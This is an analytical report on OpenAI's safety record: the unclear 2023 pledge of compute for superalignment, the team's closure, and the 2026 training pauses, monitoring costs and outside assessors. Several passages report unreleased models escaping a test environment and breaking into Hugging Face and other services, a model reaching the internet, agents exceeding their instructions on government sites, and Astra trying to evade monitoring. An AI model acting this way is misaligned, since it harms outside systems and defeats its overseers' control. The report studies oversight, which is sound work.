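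## What became of the pledge to give safety a fifth of OpenAI's computing power?

OpenAI has only once promised its safety researchers a definite share of its resources. It made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a July post announcing a new team to work on aligning AI much smarter than people. The team lasted ten months. People familiar with its work say it got far less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute, while OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI never made clear which total the fifth was based on, who would get it or when.

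### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI argued that it needed the team because training from human feedback depends on people judging a system's answers, which they won't be able to do reliably when the system is much smarter than they are. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution. It thought such a system could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and it gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

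The plan was to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align stronger systems. To get there, researchers would use AI models to help people assess other models, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it in a model's internal workings. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the worst cases. Compute was a sensible thing to promise because the plan needed a great many chips, especially in the last stage, when the automated researcher would be running.

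OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to working out how to align superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute.

OpenAI did not say how it would divide the compute between the Superalignment team and other teams, or set a schedule. It did not say whether it would count chips, hours or dollars, and it named nobody to check that it kept the pledge. The word "secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also those it had under contract.

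Many people took the pledge to cover a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post, for example, reported in a headline that the project would use a fifth of the company's compute. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and his shorthand also left out the words "secured to date".

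### How much is a fifth?

Limiting the pledge to a fifth of the compute "secured to date" makes it much smaller when compute is growing fast. Suppose OpenAI had secured an amount C when it made the pledge, used that amount in the first year, and then tripled its compute every year. Over four years it would use C, 3C, 9C and 27C, or 40C in total. The pledged fifth of C would be 0.2C, or 0.5% of that total. Spread evenly, it would come to 0.05C a year, which is 5% of the first year's compute but only about 0.2% of the fourth year's.

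The table compares this with other readings of the promise. Each percentage is the share of that year's compute that would go to the work.

| Year | Total compute | A fifth of C, spread evenly | A fifth of C, mostly in year 4 | A fifth of C every year | A fifth of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 5% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 3C | 1.7% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 3 | 9C | 0.6% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 20% |
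| 4 | 27C | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 20% |
| All four | 40C | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |

The version with most of the compute in year 4 assumes 2% of C in each of the first three years and 14% in the last. The most generous reading of the promise comes to 8C, which is 40 times the least generous reading of 0.2C.

The conclusion holds even if compute did not triple each year, which is a simplification. If it had only doubled, a fifth of C spread evenly over the four years would still be only 1.3% of the total. The meaning of "secured" affects the share about as much as the growth rate does. If compute did triple each year, and OpenAI already had contracts in July 2023 for everything it would use in the first two years, it had secured 4C, a fifth of which is 2% of the four-year total.

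Even the smallest version of the pledge was a large commitment by the standards of 2023, when few alignment researchers had access to much compute. Taken literally, though, it was for a fixed amount. OpenAI made the pledge because it expected AI to become far more capable and more dangerous, but as that happened, the share of compute going to safety work would shrink.

### What the team received

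OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024. Within days, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which drew on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. The sources said that the Superalignment team's regular budget was far below a fifth and that leaders routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Fortune.

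One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% each year, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The pledge was therefore unclear to the team as well as to the public. The team was supposed to solve the problem in four years, but it is hard to plan an experiment that needs thousands of chips for months without knowing the compute budget. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the same source said a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

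Leike resigned that May, two days after Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". He said that over the past few months his team had "sometimes" struggled for compute and that the research was getting harder to do, but he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the promise.

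Two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman in the New Yorker, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, which Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss on Lawfare. According to Tech Brew's summary, the two reporters found that the team got only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, and on its oldest hardware. Old chips do fewer calculations in an hour, so the shortfall was worse than the percentage suggests.

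Fortune reported in its headline that OpenAI "never delivered" the 20%, and all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team got nothing close to it. But the team closed ten months into a four-year promise. If OpenAI had spread a fifth of C evenly over the four years, the team would have been due about 4% of C by then, so falling short of 20% does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its promise.

The 1–2% figure is more damaging. At an even pace, the smallest version of the promise would have given the team about 5% of the first year's compute, so the team got between a fifth and two-fifths of that amount. The shortfall is smaller if the New Yorker's percentage refers to the larger amount of compute that OpenAI had by early 2024. Otherwise, the figure fits the promise comfortably only if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute near the end.

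Such a schedule would have made some technical sense, because the automated researcher would come last and need most of the chips. But if that was the plan, OpenAI's leaders could have told the team. Instead, by these accounts, OpenAI repeatedly refused the team's requests for more compute in the first year, then disbanded the team before the later years arrived.

### What the sources could know

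Members of the team could know precisely what they had asked for and what they got. They were less able to know OpenAI's total compute in July 2023, or how much compute other teams were using on the same problem. The latter amount was probably small, because Leike had said that most of the previous alignment team joined Superalignment, so there can't have been many alignment researchers elsewhere in the company.

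Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who lost an internal fight over resources may exaggerate how badly they were treated. But they also took a risk by talking, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it. Even so, the threat makes public criticism from that spring somewhat more credible. It also means that the polite farewells of others are somewhat weaker evidence of what they thought.

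For the New Yorker, Farrow and Marantz drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic. Amodei's notes cannot be the source of the 1–2% figure, since he left OpenAI years before the promise. Sutskever co-led the team and could have known its budget, but Kahn reports that he did not help direct the team after November 2023, when he voted to fire Altman, who then returned. Some of the people who spoke to Fortune may also have spoken to the New Yorker, so the two articles may not be independent.

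Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Altman's return, which left the team without the only member who had enough influence to argue for chips. A sixth said the problem had been there from the beginning. The disagreement matters because the team lost a political fight if the five are right, but if the sixth is right, OpenAI announced the promise without ever budgeting for it.

A promise to reserve compute is useful only when compute is scarce, because otherwise the team could simply ask for it. Scarcity is therefore a weak defense of OpenAI, even though chips may well have been scarce for everyone in 2023 and 2024, and every team there probably had requests refused.

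### The letter to the senators

In July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) sent Altman a dozen questions. The first was whether OpenAI would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was devoting to such research.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month that OpenAI was keeping the promise, NDTV reported. He added that the promise was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team. Altman wrote much the same on X the next day, in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

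The promise had changed a little each time someone restated it:

| | Compute | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post, July 2023 | 20% of what it had "secured to date" | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | 20% of OpenAI's computing resources | None given | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | At least 20% of what it "had secured" | "Multi-year" | AI safety across the company |
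| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | None given | "Safety efforts across the entire company" |

The original text supports Kwon on one point. OpenAI promised the compute for work on a problem rather than to a particular team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. Critics who say it promised the Superalignment team a fifth of its compute therefore overstate the pledge. Still, it would be odd for the company's "chief basic research bet" on that problem to get only a small part of the compute set aside for it.

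The post contradicts Kwon on the purpose of the compute, which was for aligning superintelligence. Near the end, OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. In July 2023 OpenAI therefore treated superintelligence alignment as separate from its other safety work, but a year later Kwon counted both toward the 20%.

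The broader purpose makes the promise very easy to keep. On the assumptions in the first table, OpenAI has to find 0.2C over four years, while its compute in the fourth year alone is 27C. Filters and monitors for a product with hundreds of millions of users could use 0.2C without anyone studying superintelligence. OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20% to the compute it covers, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This is a different quantity from the promised fifth, which is a share of the total. But if monitoring counts as a "safety effort", OpenAI could fulfil the four-year promise by monitoring less than 4% of its compute in the fourth year.

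Altman's wording dropped "secured". Read literally, it committed OpenAI to a fifth of its computing resources without any date, which on the same assumptions is 8C, or 40 times the original promise. He is unlikely to have intended that increase, since he was writing a post about "a few quick updates".

The senators made this easier by misquoting the promise. They asked about "research on AI safety" in general, so OpenAI could answer yes without claiming anything about superintelligence. They also asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so Kwon could answer without giving one.

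The pledge's four years end in July 2027. Until then, OpenAI can say the rest of the compute is still to come, and under Kwon's reading it has most likely done enough already. Under the plain meaning of the 2023 text, it appears to have fallen well behind during the only period for which outsiders have figures. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how many chip-hours it had secured by July 2023 and how many it has given to superintelligence alignment since that date.

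### Departures and closures

When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, it told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by writing that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model", with rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn interprets this to mean that they wanted much more emphasis on testing models already in development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. That gives some reason for closing the team, and it fits OpenAI's belief in learning from one release to the next. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 post, in which OpenAI argued that its current techniques would not work on superintelligence and that it needed breakthroughs.

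Many of the researchers left OpenAI altogether. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there until he quit in April 2024, said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. He had been gone for four months by then, so he must have relied partly on former colleagues, and the total depends on whom he counted as an AGI safety researcher. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, names eight who left besides Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but Goldman does not quote a different figure from the company.

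The people who left had different reasons. Kokotajlo said he lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, and thought most of the others were "individually giving up". He also complained of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about risks. Saunders (2024), another former employee, told a Senate committee that he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would "make responsible decisions about AGI" by itself. Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". In a deposition in October 2025 he said he had left because he had "a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. By then he had founded the company Safe Superintelligence, so his departure may have reduced safety research at OpenAI without reducing it overall.

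OpenAI closed a second team, AGI Readiness, in late 2024. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified about it in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the team thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and worried particularly about a few companies gaining control of most AI capability. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), OpenAI let members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none in which she could do the work she wanted, and left. She testified that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did such work. The newspaper's account of her testimony does not include any reason OpenAI gave for the closure.

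Campbell knew her own team well, but her testimony about Superalignment is less reliable. According to the newspaper, she said that team also ended in late 2024, half a year after it had closed. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose to enrich insiders, so the verdict does not decide whether OpenAI kept its promise on compute.

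OpenAI has also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, according to Ebrahim, who cites the technology newsletter Platformer. He doesn't give a reason for this closure either, but treats it as another sign that profit now comes before safety. But the team's name suggests that its job was to keep the company true to its purpose, which is different from the technical problem of aligning a model, and a company can close such a team without cancelling any experiments.

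In the latest case, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had in July disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Did the work stop or move?

OpenAI could close the Superalignment team and still continue its work, and there is a decent case for doing so. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes defended moving the Superalignment researchers into the wider research division instead of keeping them "cloistered", although he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people training the next model can test their ideas on it early, and their colleagues are more likely to use what they find. Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, acknowledged that some of those who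 stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

The case against dispersing a safety team is mostly about what happens when priorities conflict. A separate team has a leader who can argue for chips at the quarterly meeting, whereas a researcher inside a product group reports to a manager with a launch date. A separate team also has a budget and a list of members that outsiders can ask about. Once OpenAI had dispersed the Superalignment team, nobody could compare the team's compute with the pledge.

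One closure is weak evidence, since fast-growing companies reorganize all the time. Several in about two years are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how often OpenAI closes teams that have nothing to do with safety. The departures are better evidence. If the work had simply moved, most of the specialists should have moved with it, but by Kokotajlo's count nearly half of them left the company. Campbell looked for a job in which to continue the work and did not find one. OpenAI may have hired replacements since, and some of them may be just as good, but work that depends on a few experienced people is hard to sustain after such losses.

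Research on aligning superintelligence, and on whether society is ready for AGI, very probably shrank at OpenAI in 2024, while testing and monitoring of current models may well have grown, as Altman and Brockman said they intended. When the New Yorker's reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. One representative's confused reply does not prove that no such researchers exist, but it would have been a strange answer in the summer of 2023, when OpenAI made the pledge.

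Some prominent researchers would regard that as an improvement. Goldman mentions Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who considered fears of extinction overblown and AGI decades away. OpenAI can't easily make the same argument, because it had written that superintelligence could arrive this decade and that nobody knew how to control it.

Two years after the Superalignment team closed, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training and shifting resources towards safety. So its leaders can still move resources to safety quickly without a dedicated team like Superalignment. But they acted after a model had escaped, whereas the 2023 pledge was meant to get the research done beforehand.

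## What did OpenAI pay or give up for safety in 2026?

OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models in the summer and autumn of 2026, and it now uses a lot of extra compute to monitor them. This is the best evidence so far that the company will accept a real cost for safety. OpenAI said the cost was large but gave no dollar figure, so outsiders can only estimate it roughly.

### What led to the pauses

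In July, some unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment while the company was testing how well they could hack. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models on research tasks in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each task before letting it resume.

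The next warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that, after testing, it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The term comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or could plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

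OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, gives the fullest account of the first pause. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customers' products continued.

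OpenAI unveiled Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. It called Astra its most capable model yet, but said the model sometimes tries to evade human monitoring.

The second pause came on 25 September. OpenAI said the reason was that a model in training had reached the live internet, which it had assumed was impossible when it judged the run to be safe. It stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had separately disclosed, a few hours before the pause, that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions that summer while searching government websites. The agents do not seem to have obtained anything secret.

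IANS dates the event to 20 September, so OpenAI would have widened the pause about five days later. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL, gives the date as 2 September. A dropped zero would explain the difference, but if the earlier date is right, OpenAI launched Astra the next day and did not widen the pause for more than three weeks.

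OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after cutting off internet access for frontier training. The second pause lasted about six days. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

### What does the monitoring cost?

Before July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, uses tools in training or testing. It monitors all of Astra's tool use.

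The overhead of roughly 20% applies only to the inference being monitored, and OpenAI says it varies a great deal between tasks. As a share of all OpenAI's compute, it is much smaller:

added compute = 20% × monitored inference as a share of all compute

If monitored inference is 30% of all compute, a 20% overhead on it adds 6% to the total. The table gives other cases. Its last column assumes $50 billion of compute a year, roughly what Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to for 2026.

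| Monitored inference as a share of all compute | Added compute | Cost over a full year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $1bn |
| 30% | 6% | $3bn |
| 50% | 10% | $5bn |

OpenAI would pay less than this in 2026 because the expanded monitoring began in August. In the 30% case, it would pay a little over $1 billion from mid-August to the end of the year.

Outsiders don't know which row is closest to the actual share. Reinforcement learning raises the share, because a model has to produce a huge number of attempts for the training system to score, and producing them is inference. Ordinary conversations in which a model uses no tools lower it, because the new rules don't cover them.

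Even the lowest row is about $0.95 billion, which is 5% of OpenAI's research budget for 2025. Monitoring may therefore cost OpenAI more than its alignment research does. All of this counts as safety spending under the middle definition of safety work, but almost none of it does under the narrow one, which includes only research.

Constantin reported that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the monitoring. This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because much of the monitored work is OpenAI's own research, which has no customer to bill. The company could recover the cost of monitoring the rest through its ordinary prices.

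OpenAI would have paid for some of this monitoring even if it had no fear of catastrophe. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to KSL. A company whose models break into other companies' systems can expect lawsuits and may lose customers. The added cost of safety is therefore lower than the full bill.

### What did the delays cost?

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engineers rebuilt the systems in which models train. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the rebuilt systems to find weaknesses, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes as "high-compute". The delays can be expensive too, although delay never appears as an item in the accounts.

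The simplest part to estimate is the cost of idle chips. OpenAI rents most of its computing power and presumably has to pay for it whether or not it trains anything. The loss is

cost = daily cost of compute × share affected × share of those chips left idle × days

At $50 billion a year, compute costs about $137 million a day. If half of that goes to research, the two-week pause could have cost at most $0.96 billion in idle chips. That maximum assumes every research chip sat idle, but much of the research continued. If the pause affected a fifth of research compute, and OpenAI found other work for half of those chips, the loss was about $96 million. The six days in September covered more kinds of work, and the same method gives a maximum of about $0.4 billion.

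These sums leave out the work that stayed on hold after the two weeks. In mid-August OpenAI said that "a significant number of workloads" remained paused and that it was moving safety and alignment research to the new systems first. For a while, alignment researchers may have had an easier time getting chips than their colleagues, the reverse of what the Superalignment team reportedly experienced. By November OpenAI was offering outside assessors access to its "largest reinforcement learning run to date", so it had returned to training at full scale. That may be the run it held back in August, but this is not certain.

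The cost of delaying later releases is harder to estimate. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI planned to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*), but the original release date is not public. If the delay was one month and the new model would have added 10% to revenue, which was about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter, OpenAI would have lost about $330 million. It would have lost more if customers went to a rival in the meantime and never came back.

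The delays came at a bad time for OpenAI. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic, which saw no need to pause, had just overtaken it in quarterly revenue. The pauses cannot have caused this, because Anthropic moved ahead in the second quarter, before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's revenue then rose by almost 50% in the third quarter, when most of the disruption took place. Revenue stopped growing in the autumn. A delayed model, competition, prices and a lack of chips to serve customers could all have contributed, but the published figures do not separate their effects.

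OpenAI's largest loss may have been in research, but nobody outside the company can estimate it. An experiment delayed from August to October still produces its result, so the loss depends on whether those two months mattered in the race with other laboratories. In February, Anthropic raised a similar worry when it withdrew its own commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

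Together, the two pauses probably cost OpenAI between $100 million and $2 billion in idle chips and delayed revenue. OpenAI's total costs were about $255 million a day in the third quarter, so this range equals about 0.4 to 8 days of costs.

### A billion dollars for cyberdefence

On the day it unveiled Astra, OpenAI announced a $1 billion programme called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the programme is for organizations that run essential services, starting in the United States with water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits.

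The programme offers subsidized access to OpenAI's own cybersecurity tools, along with training and technical support, so a water utility could not spend its share of the $1 billion on whatever it needs most. The programme probably costs OpenAI much less than $1 billion. In 2025 the company spent 57 cents on delivering its products for every dollar of revenue. If the programme consisted entirely of free access valued at customers' prices, and the same ratio applied, OpenAI would spend about $570 million. It would not lose much in sales either, since many of these organizations would not have bought the tools at full price. Some may become paying customers when the subsidy ends.

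The programme is still useful. Small utilities have little money for security, and OpenAI expects attacks that use AI to become far more common within months. Helping defenders find flaws in their systems before attackers do is a sensible response, and a subsidy for a good tool can help them as much as cash. But the programme protects society against people who misuse AI and does very little to make OpenAI's own models aligned. It also fits OpenAI's commercial plans so well that it is weak evidence of what the company would give up for safety.

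### Outsiders inside the company

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had made a similar pledge, and both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a promise to work with external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI announced its first four "embedded assessors" on 16 November.

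Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reviews all four.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
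| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of the monitoring, should follow |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests pick up deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |

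This costs OpenAI very little money. Apollo Research's team will put in two person-years of work in total. OpenAI does give up secrecy, which matters because a critical report could damage it with customers, investors and regulators. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

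Critics say the access is much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The team can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Under those rules, an employee with a serious worry may well hesitate to speak to the team.

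OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

GovAI's independent paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months before OpenAI's announcement, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's two reports in four months would be frequent enough to meet the quarterly recommendation. But a pilot of six weeks or four months isn't continuous, and OpenAI could decline to renew it.

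Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which is fair because the assessment's main readers are the company's own researchers.

### Money for outside researchers

OpenAI also pays for some alignment research outside the company. In April 2026 it announced a Safety Fellowship that gives independent researchers funding and mentoring, according to FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Safety Fellowships as Reasoning Transparency Window Closes*, a page on a little-known website. The announcement came three months before the Hugging Face attack, so it was not a response to bad publicity about the attack.

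The page gives no budget, but only a very large fellowship would noticeably affect OpenAI's finances. Supporting 50 people at $200,000 each would cost $10 million, about as much as OpenAI spent every hour in the third quarter. The fellowship could still matter a great deal to a small field, particularly if fellows can also use OpenAI's models and compute.

### Precaution or repair?

Both pauses followed failures. OpenAI had warned for years about AI systems with badly specified goals, yet until July 2026 it let some models train with tools and without full monitoring. It added stronger protection only after its models had attacked other companies. OpenAI's monitoring and rebuilt training systems count as safety spending, but the output it lost during the pauses doesn't, because that loss was a result of the failures.

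The objection applies less well to Astra. OpenAI restricted work on that model because of what it might be able to do, under rules it first published in 2023. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. No law required the restrictions, and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

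OpenAI can also argue that learning from failures is how iterative deployment is meant to work. That approach was defensible for the Hugging Face attack, which did limited damage and led to much better safeguards. But it is a poor way to handle the dangers that OpenAI's leaders have compared to nuclear war, because a company may not get the chance to learn from a failure of that size.

### Who decided that it was safe?

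OpenAI defined the critical threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and decided when to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time. Writing about an earlier model in April, Hashim complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that the public was at the mercy of "a private company grading its own homework". He accepted that the model might be perfectly safe, but argued that no developer should be the one to decide that.

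OpenAI's record in 2026 supports him. The company tightened its security in August, but in September a model got onto the internet anyway. OpenAI tightened security again and restarted on 1 October. Three weeks later, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Perhaps none of these was serious enough to justify another pause, but OpenAI had missed them when it decided it was ready.

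In its defence, OpenAI disclosed most of these problems itself. It told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, and it promised to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model's abilities. Outside testing gives OpenAI better information, but OpenAI still makes the release decision.

### The fears of its staff

In November more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely, and the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers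 and employees also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

This is serious evidence, because these people are close to the models and have a financial interest in their success. But the sources were anonymous and came from inside and outside the two companies, and Mills does not say how many work at OpenAI or what share of its staff agrees with them.

If OpenAI is holding back a much better model because it isn't safe, the lost sales could easily exceed every other cost in this section. But OpenAI still benefits from unreleased models by using them internally. One helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Keeping a model inside the company also doesn't remove the danger. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and Anthropic's spokesperson has made the same point about Anthropic's own models.

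An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI could meet those requirements and still build ever more powerful models for its own use, so they do not address the demand from employees who want it to stop training. Altman has gone further in public. He called a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing the company had published in a while. Such limits would put OpenAI at much less of a disadvantage than stopping alone, because its rivals would have to slow down too.

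## Does the OpenAI Foundation's giving close the gap?

The OpenAI Foundation's giving has not closed the gap yet. The Foundation could sell part of its large stake in the company to pay for safety work that the company leaves undone. It has pledged $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", its name for protecting society against AI's risks. But in 2025 it gave almost nothing towards preventing catastrophe. Its giving grew quickly in 2026, but is still small compared with the Foundation's wealth and the company's spending.

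### The tax return for 2025

In December 2026 the New York Times published details of the Foundation's latest tax return. According to the Times, as quoted by Slashdot, the Foundation's $167 billion in assets consisted of about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and about $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. That makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025.

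| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Giving planned for the year from March 2026 | at least $1 billion | 0.6% |
| A 5% yearly payout | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| The whole pledge to health and AI resilience | $25 billion | 15% |

Nearly all of the $41 million went to community nonprofits. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 208 American community organizations received $40.5 million in December 2025. That leaves about $500,000, though the remainder could be anything from zero to about $1 million because the total is rounded. There is no sign that any of it went to work on catastrophic risk.

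The 5% in the table comes from US law, which requires private foundations, such as the Gates Foundation, to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year so that they cannot hold on to their money indefinitely. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it, but it is still a useful comparison. Five percent of the OpenAI Foundation's investment assets would be about 200 times what it gave.

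Applying the 5% rule to all of 2025 is unfair, though, because the Foundation began the year with about $14 million on hand and received its stake only in late October. Scaling the 5% down to the roughly nine weeks it held the stake gives about $1.5 billion, which a private foundation would have until the end of 2026 to pay. The full $8.35 billion or more for 2026 would be due by the end of 2027. The Foundation's giving in 2026 and 2027 will therefore be a much better measure of its generosity than its 2025 tax return, which is a poor one.

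The $167 billion also overstates what the Foundation can spend soon, because it includes the warrant for more shares, which may never pay out. Five percent of the equity alone is about $7 billion.

### The first billion

In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in health, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. That sum includes the first payments towards the $25 billion.

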